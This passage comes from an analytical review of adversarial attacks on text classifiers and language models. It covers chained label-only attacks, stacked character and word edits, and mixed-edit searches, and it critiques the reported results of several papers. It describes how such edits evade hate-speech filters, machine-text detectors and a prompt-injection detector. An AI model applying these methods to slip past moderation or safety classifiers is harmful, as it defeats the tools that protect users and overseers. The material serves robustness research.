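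In *OASIS*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues searched systematically for an ordered chain of three attacks that changes the classifier's label for many texts with few edits. They chose from seven attacks that use only the classifier's output label: HQAAttack, VIWHard, TextHacker, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, SSPAttack and LimeAttack. They gave the chain the same query budget as each single attack.

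The researchers run the search on a local classifier, a BERT model that labels short film reviews. They test each candidate chain on 100 reviews that this model labels correctly. Each attack can use at most 1,000 queries per review and change at most 10% of the words, and the similarity score must be at least 0.9. They record the chain's attack success rate and the average perturbation rate of its successful texts.

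The genetic algorithm starts with 30 random chains. To make a new one, it keeps the beginning of one chain and fills the remaining places from another, skipping any attack already present. For example, keeping A from A → B → C and filling the rest from D → A → E gives A → D → E. The algorithm then has a 20% chance of swapping two attacks in the new chain or replacing one. It selects the best of the old and new chains after each round and runs for up to ten rounds.

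The result is a set of 11 chains that represent different compromises. No chain in the set is worse than another on both success and edits. To choose among them, the researchers imagine an ideal chain that has the highest success rate in the set and the fewest edits, and a worst chain that has the lowest success rate and the most edits. They put both measures on a common scale and calculate

closeness = distance to worst ÷ (distance to ideal + distance to worst).

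A chain at a distance of 0.4 from the ideal and 0.8 from the worst scores 0.67. A chain with the highest success rate but the most edits might be at a distance of 1 from both, and would score 0.5. Balanced chains therefore tend to score higher than those that do well on only one measure.

A genetic algorithm is an elaborate way to search only 210 chains. Testing each chain once would be certain to find the best ones on the development texts, although Chen and colleagues call this impractical. The genetic algorithm can make up to 330 evaluations, counting repeats, if each round produces 30 new chains. It would be more useful for longer chains or a larger pool of attacks.

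The chosen chain runs HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. HQAAttack starts from an edited text that the victim already mislabels, then reduces the number of changed words and chooses closer substitutes. VIWHard uses its own model to estimate which words matter, without querying the victim, and then searches for substitutes with a genetic algorithm. *TextHacker* (2022) describes an attack that changes many words at random until the label flips, then tries to undo as many changes as possible. The attack learns which words matter from how earlier substitutions affected the label.

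### The gain over the best single attack

Chen and colleagues tested this chain unchanged on five victim models and four new datasets: SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), AG News (news by topic), Yahoo (questions by topic) and Yelp (business reviews). The victims include DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, one following instructions without training on the task (zero-shot) and one fine-tuned for it. Each test used 1,000 texts, with results averaged over three runs.

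The table gives the chain's success rate, followed by that of the best of the seven single attacks and the difference in percentage points.

| Victim | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 52.3 / 36.5 (+15.8) | 60.3 / 59.1 (+1.2) | 79.8 / 76.1 (+3.7) | 85.2 / 81.4 (+3.8) |
| WordLSTM | 38.7 / 29.6 (+9.1) | 42.5 / 42.2 (+0.3) | 66.1 / 62.2 (+3.9) | 89.3 / 81.4 (+7.9) |
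| DistilBERT | 44.8 / 43.8 (+1.0) | 36.8 / 32.5 (+4.3) | 61.2 / 55.6 (+5.6) | 75.1 / 73.9 (+1.2) |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7 / 47.2 (+1.5) | 60.4 / 53.6 (+6.8) | 51.5 / 49.4 (+2.1) | 40.1 / 38.3 (+1.8) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0 / 37.5 (+4.5) | 41.2 / 40.4 (+0.8) | 56.5 / 55.8 (+0.7) | 64.2 / 61.3 (+2.9) |

Trying several attacks in turn succeeds more often than the best single attack in all 20 cases. The gains range from 0.3 to 15.8 points, with a median of 3.3. Eight are below 2 points and could be due to chance, which can't be checked without paired results that the published averages don't include.

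In 13 of the 20 cases, the chain was almost certain to match or beat the best single attack. That attack is HQAAttack (tied once with LeapAttack), which also runs first in the chain with the full budget, so the other two attacks can only add successes. The remaining seven cases are a harder test because the best single attack isn't in the chain. It is LimeAttack on all four datasets with zero-shot Qwen2.5, LeapAttack in two cases and TextHoaxer in one. The chain still beat it in all seven, by between 1.2 and 9.1 points.

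The table also favours the single attacks, because it compares the chain with whichever one turned out best. An attacker who chose in advance might have picked HQAAttack, which was among the three strongest in the development tests. The chain's median gain over HQAAttack is just over 4 points, not much more than its gain over the best single attack. But against zero-shot Qwen2.5, HQAAttack succeeds on only 16% to 19% of texts, and the chain is ahead by 24 to 41 points. VIWHard, the second attack in the chain, succeeds on 36% to 45% of those texts by itself. A chain is therefore most useful to an attacker who doesn't know which attack works well against the victim.

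The two chains from the 2024 competition, which Chen and colleagues also tested, did much worse under the same limits. The chain of greedy search and TextFooler beat the best of the seven single attacks in 4 of the 20 cases, and the chain of BERT-Attack and the genetic algorithm did so in none. The query budget may be part of the reason. In the earlier benchmark that Lewoniewski and colleagues took as their baseline, the standard genetic algorithm alone used an average of 1,215 queries per text on fact checking with BERT, more than the whole chain could use here. These results don't show whether the older chains improve on their own members, because the seven single attacks are different algorithms from those members.

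The experiment also doesn't compare combined attacks with repeated runs of one attack, because the search excludes chains such as HQAAttack → HQAAttack → HQAAttack. If HQAAttack sometimes stops before using all its queries, a second run from a different starting point could flip some of the texts that VIWHard and TextHacker now flip.

### Why the three strongest attacks make a weaker chain

Attacks that succeed more often alone do not always add more to a chain. Chen and colleagues took the three attacks with the highest success rates in the development tests and ran them on SST-2 with fine-tuned Qwen2.5, in the order HQAAttack, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack. On this test, HQAAttack alone flips 37.5% of texts, TextHoaxer 29.2% and SSPAttack 23.9%. Adding TextHoaxer and SSPAttack raised the chain's success rate by only 2.6 points, to 40.1%. VIWHard and TextHacker added 4.5 points, although they are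 the weakest of the seven attacks on this test, at 17.7% and 18.7%.

Later attacks in a chain can add successes only on texts where the first one fails. HQAAttack fails on 62.5% of the texts here. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack succeed on about 4% of those, and VIWHard and TextHacker on about 7%. An attack with a high overall success rate adds little to the chain if most of its successes are on texts where HQAAttack already succeeds.

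To show this overlap, the researchers used the 100 development reviews to make a matrix with one row and one column for each attack. The diagonal gives the number of texts each attack flips, and the shade of every other cell shows how much two attacks overlap. The cells for HQAAttack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack are all relatively dark.

However, strong attacks would flip many of the same texts even if their successes were unrelated. Two attacks that each flip 60 of 100 texts would have about 36 in common by chance, and two that each flip 20 would have about 4. If the shade represents the number of shared texts, dark cells between the strongest attacks are partly due to their strength. The success rates of the chains are better evidence of how well the attacks complement each other.

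One likely reason for the overlap is that these three attacks search in similar ways. HQAAttack and SSPAttack both start with an edited text that the classifier mislabels, then reduce the changes. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes TextHoaxer as another attack that starts far from the original text and moves back towards it. VIWHard instead starts by looking for important words. This explanation is incomplete, though, because TextHacker also starts with a heavily altered text and was still chosen for the chain.

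How much the attacks' successes overlap also depends on the victim model and the data. On AG News with zero-shot Qwen2.5, the three attacks in the chosen chain succeed on 19.3%, 45.4% and 19.5% of texts when run alone. If their successes were independent, the chain would succeed on 64.5% of texts. It actually succeeds on 60.4%, 15 points more than its best attack alone. On Yahoo with the fine-tuned model, independence would give 73.1%, but the chain reaches only 56.5%. Such differences can't be predicted from a development set of film reviews, so attacks that complement each other well there may not do so elsewhere.

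### A chain that scores below its first attack

One result contradicts the procedure Chen and colleagues describe. On Yahoo with fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the chain of the three strongest attacks succeeds on 49.5% of texts, while HQAAttack, the first attack in that chain, succeeds on 55.8% when run alone. As described, HQAAttack receives the original text and all 1,000 queries in both cases, and the other two attacks run only if it fails. The chain should therefore succeed at least as often as HQAAttack alone, apart from random variation, and a gap of 6.3 points is unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 texts.

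A separate query limit for each attack could explain the gap. HQAAttack finds an edited text that the classifier mislabels, then uses more queries to reduce the changes. If the chain stopped it early, more of its texts would still exceed the 10% limit on changed words, and the chain would discard them. Liang and colleagues also note that attacks of this type need many queries for refinement.

But Chen and colleagues don't mention such a limit, and their formula gives each attack the whole remaining budget. Their settings include M = 50 without defining M. This is probably not a limit on queries, because *PivotAttack*, which shares two authors with *OASIS*, uses M for the number of similar words considered as substitutes.

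The perturbation rates show that the problem also affects the chosen chain, which starts with HQAAttack too. On the same victim and dataset, HQAAttack alone changes 2.4% of the words in its successful texts, and the chain changes 4.4%. The chain has only 0.7 points more successes. Even if each additional success changed the maximum of 10% of the words, the average would rise only to

(55.8 × 2.4% + 0.7 × 10%) ÷ 56.5 ≈ 2.5%.

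HQAAttack can't have produced the same texts inside the chain as it did alone. The results on AG News with fine-tuned Qwen2.5 have the same problem. The figure is 4.0% for HQAAttack and 6.0% for the chain, and the chain's success rate is 0.8 points higher.

The single-attack figures may be the unusual ones. HQAAttack changes between 3.8% and 4.2% of the words in Yahoo texts against WordCNN, WordLSTM and DistilBERT, so 2.4% is low. The researchers may have run the single attacks on fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with different settings from the chains. A randomly chosen chain of SSPAttack, LimeAttack and VIWHard also suggests this. It reached 42.6% on Yahoo against this model, although none of the three attacks exceeds 22.1% alone. The attacks may complement each other unusually well, but a difference in conditions between the chains and the single attacks could also explain the gap.

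The published tables aren't enough to determine the cause. Without the four results on fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the median gain over the best single attack is about 3.8 points instead of 3.3, so the main finding doesn't depend on them. The evidence that the search finds better chains depends more on this victim, because all the comparisons with other ways of choosing a chain from the seven attacks use it.

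In one of those comparisons, the researchers searched for the highest success rate and ignored the number of edits. This produced VIWHard → HQAAttack → TextHoaxer, which did almost as well as the chosen chain on SST-2 (40.8% compared with 42.0%) but reached only 27.3% on Yahoo. VIWHard may have used up most of the queries on the longer Yahoo texts before HQAAttack started. If so, the low rate on Yahoo is due to the shared query budget and the order of the attacks, and is weak evidence about whether the search should count edits.

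### Running every attack on every text

A chain stops at the first edited text it accepts. An attacker can instead run all the attacks on every text and choose the best successful edit, but this takes more queries.

In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) tried several attacks in turn with a method called PromptAttack. It prompts a large language model to rewrite a text so that the same model will misclassify it. The method uses nine instructions, three each for editing characters, words and sentences, such as adding typos, replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing the sentence. A filter rejects rewrites that change too many words or have too low a BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning.

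The combined version tries different instructions on each text and keeps the successful rewrite with the highest BERTScore. If none succeeds, it returns the original. If a typo scoring 0.95 and a paraphrase scoring 0.90 both change the label, it keeps the typo, whereas a chain that tried the paraphrase first would keep the paraphrase. Choosing by score improves the quality of the edited texts without losing any successes.

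Against GPT-3.5, PromptAttack had a success rate of 75.23% on SST-2, compared with 33.04% for texts from the AdvGLUE benchmark. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, the rates were 39.61% and 14.76%. These differences don't measure the benefit of combining instructions, because AdvGLUE also combines attacks and wasn't made for GPT-3.5. Its texts came from several character, word and sentence attacks on BERT-type models. A better comparison would be with the strongest of the nine instructions, ideally given nine attempts, since a language model can write a different version each time.

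*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares trying several attacks in turn with using the strongest single attack, but does not give both the same number of queries. The main target is Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026. Jev receives the possible answers together with the text, so the same model can classify reviews, filter spam or choose a tool for a user's request. The eight text attacks include DeepWordBug, TextFooler, SCPN and two of the PromptAttack instructions. The researchers also altered the sensor readings in two tasks that use them.

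Jev correctly answered 1,119 of the unedited requests in the main comparison, and at least one attack made it answer wrongly on 69.7% of these. To see how often this happens without an attack, Lan and colleagues sent each unedited request eight more times. Jev made at least one error on only about 1.4% of the requests, and on no more than 10% in any of the 16 groups of tasks. Random variation in the model's answers therefore explains very little of the combined success rate.

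However, many of the successful edits were not valid. The researchers had two other language models answer each edited request without seeing the correct answer, and accepted the edit only if both answered correctly. With this check, the combined success rate fell to 36.6%.

The strongest single attack was Charmer, which searches for small changes to individual characters. All eight text attacks ran on four of the groups, which contain 488 requests. The table's "checked" columns count only successes that passed the two models' check.

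| Task | Charmer | All eight | Charmer, checked | All eight, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 94.9% | 96.9% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 95.1% | 99.5% | 28.4% | 52.0% |
| Injected instructions (PromptShield) | 92.1% | 95.5% | 56.2% | 68.5% |
| SMS spam | 83.5% | 83.5% | 50.5% | 54.6% |

Over all four groups, combining the attacks raised the success rate from 92.2% to 95.1%. Counting only edits that passed the check, the rate rose more, from 44.1% to 59.2%. Charmer changes Jev's answer so often that the other attacks can add little before the check. But more than half of its successes fail the check, and the other attacks often produce a valid edit for the same request.

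A fallback chain would obtain this larger gain only if it checked each edited text before accepting it and tried the next attack when the text failed. If it instead stopped as soon as the label changed, a chain with Charmer in first place would stop at Charmer's edit on 92% of the requests, even if that edit was invalid and another attack had a valid one.

The gain of 15 points also reflects more queries. Charmer used an average of 5,756 per request, and the eight attacks together used about 8,281, or 44% more. With the additional 2,500 queries, Charmer might have found valid alternatives to some of its rejected edits. The combination also gave the checkers several edited texts per request instead of one, which increases the chance that they accept an invalid edit.

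The remaining 12 groups have no results for Charmer, and the strongest attack varies between them. One of these groups has to be left out because TextFooler ran on only 45 of its 60 requests. TextFooler's success rate there is 4.4% and the combination's is 3.3%, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same requests. Across the other 15 groups, including the four in the table, the combination's median gain over the best single attack is 3.4 percentage points before the check and 6.7 after it.

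Before the check, combining attacks helped most on a task of identifying unsafe content. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and TextFooler each succeeded on 41.7% of the requests, and all the attacks together succeeded on 60.0%. After the check, the rates were 18.3% for DeepWordBug, 5.0% for TextFooler and 25.0% for the combination. The check can also change which single attack is best. On a task of choosing the more relevant of two passages, TextFooler changed the most answers, 95.9%, but only 4.1% of the requests had a TextFooler edit that passed the check. DeepWordBug had the best checked rate of any single attack, at 8.2%, and the combination reached 20.4%.

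## Do several kinds of edit in one text do more damage than the strongest kind?

Combining several kinds of edit in one text usually does a little more damage than the strongest kind alone, but often less than the sum of their separate effects. In some experiments, the combination does less damage than a single kind of edit. Combinations also tend to involve more editing. In an experiment where combinations and single kinds of edit can be matched by the number of changed characters, they do almost exactly the same damage.

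The attacker chooses the edits in these stacks in advance, without looking at the classifier's scores, so the final text can contain edits that weaken the attack.

### Adding up, adding nothing and overwriting

Suppose a classifier gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a positive score of 90%. Misspelling "Perfect" lowers the score to 70%, and replacing "performance" with a synonym lowers it to 65%. If the effects add up, making both edits lowers the score to 45% and changes the label to negative, though neither edit would change it alone. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, gives a similar example from driving, in which a lane-detection model may work in fog or with motion blur but fail when both are present.

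Another possibility is that the first edit does all the damage. Some classifiers look up whole words in a fixed vocabulary and treat "Perfcet" as an unknown word. Replacing a letter with a number as well gives "P3rfcet", which is still an unknown word, so the score stays the same.

An edit can also undo an earlier one. Random capitals turn "Perfect" into "PeRFect", which may confuse a case-sensitive classifier. If the next edit puts the whole text in lower case, the word becomes "perfect".

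### Why order matters

The order of edits matters when one removes something that another depends on. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of edit in a fixed order: they made the spelling informal (for example, changing "you" to "u"), then added typos, then removed punctuation and capital letters. The informal edit has to come first because it looks words up in a dictionary and would miss misspelt ones.

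Applying the edits in the opposite order would produce a different text. The typo rule skips words of fewer than three letters, so once "you" has become "u", the typo step leaves it alone. If the typos came first, "you" could end up as "yuo".

Later edits also fall on words that earlier ones have already changed. At a setting of 0.3, where each rule has a 30% chance of acting at each opportunity, the three edits separately change 25%, 27% and 16% of the words, a total of 69% before rounding. The stack changes only 47%. If the edits fell on words independently, the stack would change about 54%, so either they tend to fall on the same words or some edits prevent others.

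Ryu and colleagues don't test the opposite order. Neither do Liu and colleagues, who combined non-native English with typos and always added the typos last. Their experiments therefore explain how order could matter but don't measure its effect.

### When one edit already breaks the classifier

An early study of hate-speech detection shows how a combination of edits can look powerful when one of them causes all the damage. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) attacked seven classifiers with six kinds of edit, including typos, extra spaces, missing spaces and harmless words added at the end. They then combined two of these by removing all the spaces and adding the word "love".

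They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts that a classifier finds with the share of its hate labels that are correct. A classifier that finds no hateful texts scores 0. Five of the seven classifiers work with whole words, and their original scores were between 0.43 and 0.76. Removing the spaces alone reduced all five to 0.00 or 0.01. Adding "love" as well left them at 0.00 or 0.01, since the scores could hardly fall further.

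Gröndahl and colleagues added the word "love" anyway because a text without spaces becomes a single unknown word, and its label depends on how the classifier treats unknown words. A classifier that associates them with hate speech would still give the right answer. Adding "love" pushes such a classifier towards the harmless label, so the attack could also work on a kind of classifier that wasn't among the five they attacked.

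The other two classifiers use short sequences of characters, and removing spaces leaves many of these intact. On these classifiers, the combined edits did slightly more damage than removing spaces alone, but less than adding words alone.

| Classifier | Unedited | Spaces removed | 10–50 harmless words added | Spaces removed and "love" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
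| Multilayer perceptron | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

However, one condition adds 10 to 50 words and the stack adds only one, so the figures don't show that removing spaces weakens the effect of added words. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove the spaces and add the same 10 to 50 words. They also labelled the stack's scores as an average over both categories and the other scores as applying to hate speech only. The difference in labels is probably a mistake, since these two classifiers score 0.75 on unedited text in both sets.

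Combining the two edits also lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective service gave to nine sentences, from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test the edits separately on Perspective, so either one may have caused the drop. Perspective has also changed since 2018.

The more often a single kind of edit succeeds, the less a combination can add. Kahu and Ahuja (2025) report in *All You Need is "Leet"* that their best perturbation evaded hate-speech detectors for 86.8% of hateful texts, so a combination could improve on it by at most 13.2 percentage points.

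### Single edits and mixes against detectors of machine-written text

Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) make a wider comparison in *Modeling the Attack*. They trained classifiers to distinguish news texts written by people from those written by 13 language models, then tested 18 kinds of edit at the character, word and sentence levels, and an "All Mix" condition for each level.

One of the classifiers is based on ModernBERT, a newer variant of BERT. The researchers trained it on edited texts as well as unedited ones, a defence called adversarial training. The table gives the share of machine-written texts it detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. Each column is ordered from the most damaging condition to the least.

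| Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters: 43.5% | All Mix: 53.3% | All Mix: 48.8% |
| All Mix: 59.3% | Insertion: 56.1% | Paraphrase: 51.2% |
| Keyboard typos: 70.0% | Reordering: 62.1% | Splitting: 52.3% |
| Insertion: 70.5% | Synonyms: 69.6% | Fusion: 54.0% |
| Swaps: 73.5% | Antonyms: 71.5% | Reordering: 55.9% |
| Upper and lower case: 75.8% | Deletion: 74.2% | Changed tense: 65.4% |
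| Deletion: 84.3% | | |
| Punctuation: 96.9% | | |
| Invisible characters: 98.7% | | |

Mixing several kinds of edit does more damage than the strongest kind alone at the word level, by 2.8 percentage points, and at the sentence level, by 2.4. At the character level, the mix does much less damage. Replacing letters with look-alikes, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one, reduces the detection rate to 43.5%, while the mix leaves it at 59.3%.

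Teja and colleagues don't say how they built the mixes or whether they held the amount of editing equal, so the character mix could be weak for at least two reasons. If they divided a fixed amount of editing among eight kinds, the mix would contain far fewer look-alike letters and more edits that hardly affect the detector, such as invisible characters. If they applied every edit at full strength, later edits may have deleted or replaced some of the look-alikes.

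The texts in "All Mix" may each contain several edits or only one. If each contained only one, with equal numbers of each edit and a fixed threshold, the detection rate would be the average of the single-edit rates, which is 66.7% for words and 55.8% for sentences. The actual rates are lower than for any single edit, so at least some of the texts probably contain several.

The small advantages of the word and sentence mixes are also uncertain. The test set includes about 1,400 machine-written texts, and in samples of that size, two rates near 50% could differ by two or three points by chance. The paper reports only averages, not results paired by text.

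The threshold is a bigger problem. Only about 109 of the test texts are by people, so a 1% limit on false positives allows just one, and the whole comparison depends on the scores of one or two human texts. The paper describes applying the attacks to the entire collection. If this includes the human texts in the test set, the threshold may shift from one condition to the next. That would help explain why word insertion is the mildest word edit when 5% false positives are allowed (92.6% detection) but the most damaging single one when only 1% are allowed (56.1%).

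Raising the false positive limit to 5% allows five errors on human texts instead of one. At this limit, the word mix reduces detection to 72.3%, compared with 85.6% for the strongest single edit, which is now deletion. The sentence mix reduces it to 65.4%, compared with 69.5% for paraphrase. The character mix (75.2%) and look-alike letters (74.3%) have almost the same effect. The word and sentence mixes lower detection more than the strongest single edit at both thresholds, but the size of the difference changes.

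Teja and colleagues also tested a second version of the detector, which first converts each text to a standard form, for example by undoing common manipulations. It then measures how much the text changed and uses the measurements as evidence. Look-alike letters were much less effective against this version, which had a detection rate of 92.1% at 1% false positives. All three mixes did more damage than the strongest single edit, but only by 0.9 points for characters and 2.8 points each for words and sentences.

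The mixes did far more damage to detectors that had not been trained on this task. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, detected 85.7% of unedited machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. This fell to 14.2% with the character mix, 7.4% with the word mix and 0.5% with the sentence mix. There are no results for single edits on these detectors, so a paraphrase alone might have had nearly the same effect.

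### Non-native English and typos

A factorial experiment tests every combination of edits, including no edits, so two kinds of edit require four conditions. Liu and colleagues used this design in April 2026, testing standard and non-native English, each with and without typos. They set the typo rate at 10%, 40% or 70%.

A rewriting system produced the non-native versions by simplifying the grammar and adding features typical of writers whose first language is, for example, Arabic or Japanese. A second program inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped letters based on the keyboard layout. Both programs work without feedback from the classifier under attack.

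The attacks target language models that answer questions, not classifiers fine-tuned for one task, so the results don't directly show how a spam filter or sentiment classifier would behave. The tasks closest to classification have a limited set of answers, such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which the model chooses one of four. The table gives the accuracy losses in percentage points with a typo rate of 70%, averaged over eight first languages. The last column is the interaction term, the sum of the separate losses minus the combined loss.

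| Model | Non-native English | Typos | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 26.9 | 12.8 |

For the first three models, the combined loss is nearly the sum of the losses from each edit alone. Non-native English does more damage than typos, and adding typos to it increases the loss by 4.4 to 5.4 points. Across all four models, the extra loss from combining edits, compared with the strongest edit alone, grows with the typo rate. It is less than 1 point at a rate of 10%, between 2 and 4 points at 40%, and between 4 and 7 points at 70%.

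LLaMA appears to be an exception, with a combined loss far below the sum of the separate losses. Liu and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that one edit has already done most of the damage that either could do. But LLaMA's reported accuracy on unedited questions is doubtful. It is 69.2%, the same as Qwen's, and falls to 58.7% with the lightest typos, a much steeper drop than for any other model. Any error in this figure would change the interaction term by the same amount. If the true accuracy were 60%, for example, the term would be 3.6 points. The stack's gain of 6.3 points over non-native English alone would stay the same, since that comparison doesn't use the unedited accuracy.

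The paper also describes a strong interaction for ChatGPT-5.2 on MMLU, averaging 10.8 points over the three typo rates, but the paper's own accuracy figures give an average close to zero.

On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the interaction term averages 0.1 points. With 70% typos, however, the separate losses add up to about 24 to 41 points, while the combined loss stays between 26 and 33. This suggests that the edits overlap in the weaker models and slightly reinforce each other in the stronger ones, and that these effects roughly cancel in the average.

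On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, non-native English lowers accuracy by about 10 to 12 points and typos lower it by about 3. Together they lower it by about 13 to 16 points at the highest typo rate, and the interaction term is small but positive for all four models.

Comparable tests of fine-tuned classifiers seem to be rare. Gröndahl and colleagues never add "love" on its own, and Teja and colleagues give no result for their adversarially trained detector on unedited texts, so the interaction can't be fully calculated from either study. Such tests may be rare partly because they need many conditions. Testing every combination of three kinds of edit, including no edits, takes eight conditions, and doing the same for the eight character edits that Teja and colleagues tested would take 256.

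### More kinds of edit or just more editing

In the study of non-native English, the combined condition included both kinds of edit at full strength, so the additional losses could come from mixing the two kinds or from making more edits.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) varied the number of edits per text, up to five, but used only one kind of edit at a time. They chose edits that people can't see, or can barely see, on a screen: invisible characters, look-alike letters, control characters that reverse the stored order of letters, and control characters that delete a letter from the display but not from the stored text.

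A single edit was often enough to reduce performance significantly, and three made most of the models practically useless. So more edits can do much more damage even when they are all of the same kind. Unlike a fixed stack of edits, these experiments used a genetic search to choose where to put the edits, and three edits gave the search many more arrangements to try than one did.

The kind of edit still mattered. Look-alike letters, reordering and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxic comment classifier by up to 75%, but adding up to five invisible characters had no effect. Invisible characters also had no effect on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models discard the invisible characters before processing the text, or that the training data already contained them. An attacker who used only invisible characters would gain nothing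 by adding more of them, but could gain a great deal by adding look-alike letters. As with fallback chains, using several kinds of edit helps most when the attacker is unfamiliar with the classifier.

Ryu and colleagues' experiments compare variety and quantity more directly. They asked four language models to judge whether each of 3,822 passages supports person A, person B or neither, a three-label classification task. At the 0.3 setting, the stack of three edits changed more labels than any one of them alone. The rate rose from 1.2% to 1.8% for Gemma-4-12B, from 1.9% to 2.1% for GPT-5.4, from 4.3% to 6.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 10.7% to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

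Part of this small gain disappears when the comparison includes a fourth kind of edit that is not in the stack. It resembles the informal edit but ends each sentence with a word such as "lah" or "yaar". Alone, it changed 12.0% of Llama's labels and 2.1% of GPT-5.4's, rates equal or nearly equal to the stack's. The size of the gain also depends on chance. When the researchers repeated the stack on Llama with different random choices, the rate varied from 10.9% to 12.4%, and the lowest rate was barely above the 10.7% for typos.

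Ryu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the variety of edits causes the damage. They focus on passages that a model judged neutral before the edits and judged to favour one person afterwards. The stack at 0.3 caused 530 such changes among about 8,300 neutral judgments. Typos at 0.7 caused 528, although they altered 58% of the words and the stack altered only 47%.

But the share of altered words understates the editing in a stack, because several edits can fall on the same word. The researchers also measured the distance in characters between the edited and original texts, relative to their length. The two conditions are equal by that measure, and two other pairs are nearly equal.

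| Edits and setting | Words changed | Character distance | Neutral judgments changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds, 0.1 | 21% | 0.24 | 408 |
| Typos only, 0.3 | 27% | 0.22 | 413 |
| All three kinds, 0.3 | 47% | 0.43 | 530 |
| Typos only, 0.7 | 58% | 0.42 | 528 |
| All three kinds, 0.5 | 64% | 0.53 | 633 |
| Typos only, 1.0 | 76% | 0.51 | 637 |

In each pair, typos alone do as much damage as a stack of different edits that changes about the same number of characters. Combining kinds of edit does more damage only if the limit is on changed words, because several changes to one word then count as one. The counts are totals for all four models and come mostly from Llama and Qwen3, so typos alone may not match the stack on the two more robust models.

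Few of these changes would help someone trying to hide biased text, either. The stack at 0.3 switched the models' judgments from biased to neutral only 79 times out of almost 7,000 opportunities. Typos at 0.7 did so 85 times.

Stacks can alter a text more than typos can because the typo rule changes each word only once. Typos reach their maximum at a character distance of 0.51, where they change 637 judgments. The stack at its highest setting reaches a distance of 0.64 and changes 1,210. At that setting, "the stamina of Debra Reeves" becomes "da stamnaa foff dwbraaa reevse", and Ryu and colleagues did not test whether people could still read such passages. There is also no single edit of equal size to compare with the stack, so the larger number of changed judgments could again be due to the amount of editing.

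## Does a search that can mix kinds of edit beat one confined to a single kind?

A search that can choose among several kinds of edit usually succeeds more often than the same search with only one kind. In the most direct test, adding typos to word replacement raised the success rate by 4 to 30 percentage points. But the quality of the search can matter more than the variety of edits. Charmer, which changes only single characters, succeeds far more often than TextBugger, which can also replace words. Against undefended classifiers, Charmer nearly always succeeds.

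Most papers on mixed searches compare a complete new algorithm with other people's attacks. The new algorithm usually gets its candidate edits from a different source and chooses among them differently, so either difference could explain a higher success rate.

### Why more options can make a search worse

Adding a kind of edit enlarges the search space without removing any text from it. Suppose an attacker can reach the texts in set A with synonyms, and those in set B with synonyms, misspellings or both, under the same limit on changed words. If g(x′) is the score that the victim gives the wrong label for the edited text x′, then

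max g(x′) over A ≤ max g(x′) over B.

The best reachable attack therefore can't become weaker when the attacker gains another kind of edit. But it is hard to find, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of words that may change. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for some simple classifiers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Most attacks instead use a greedy search, which keeps the edit that helps most at each step and usually doesn't reverse earlier choices.

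A greedy search can fail because it has more options. Suppose an attacker may change two words of "Perfect performance by the actor", each once. The table gives the positive score for every combination of edits, and the label changes when the score falls below 50%.

| | "performance" | "showing" | "perfromance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect" | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| "Spotless" | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| "Perfcet" | 68% | 60% | 55% |

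A search limited to synonyms tries "Spotless" and "showing" separately and keeps "Spotless", which lowers the score more. It then adds "showing", the score falls to 45%, and the attack succeeds. A mixed search tries all four single edits and keeps "Perfcet", at 68%. A second edit can then lower the score only to 60% or 55%, so the attack fails, even though the search was allowed to use "Spotless showing". It also uses six queries, compared with three for the synonym search.

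Lei and colleagues identified a condition under which greedy search can't go too far wrong. They define f(S) as the highest score that the target label can reach if the attacker changes only words in the set S. If f has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, a greedy choice of words achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. Diminishing returns means that permission to change another word, w, is worth at least as much when few other words can change as when more can:

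f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains X.

The example violates this condition. If "Perfect" has to stay, allowing "performance" to change raises the highest negative score from 1% to 10%, a gain of 9 points. If "Perfect" can change too, allowing "performance" to change raises the score from 32% to 55%, a gain of 23 points. An attacker mixes kinds of edit to find ones that reinforce each other like this, but these are the edits a greedy search is most likely to miss.

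Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for two simplified networks: a convolutional network that processes the text in windows that don't overlap, and a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. Both proofs need further assumptions, and neither covers BERT. Even where the guarantee holds, 63% of the possible gain may not be enough to change the label.

### Typos added to word replacement

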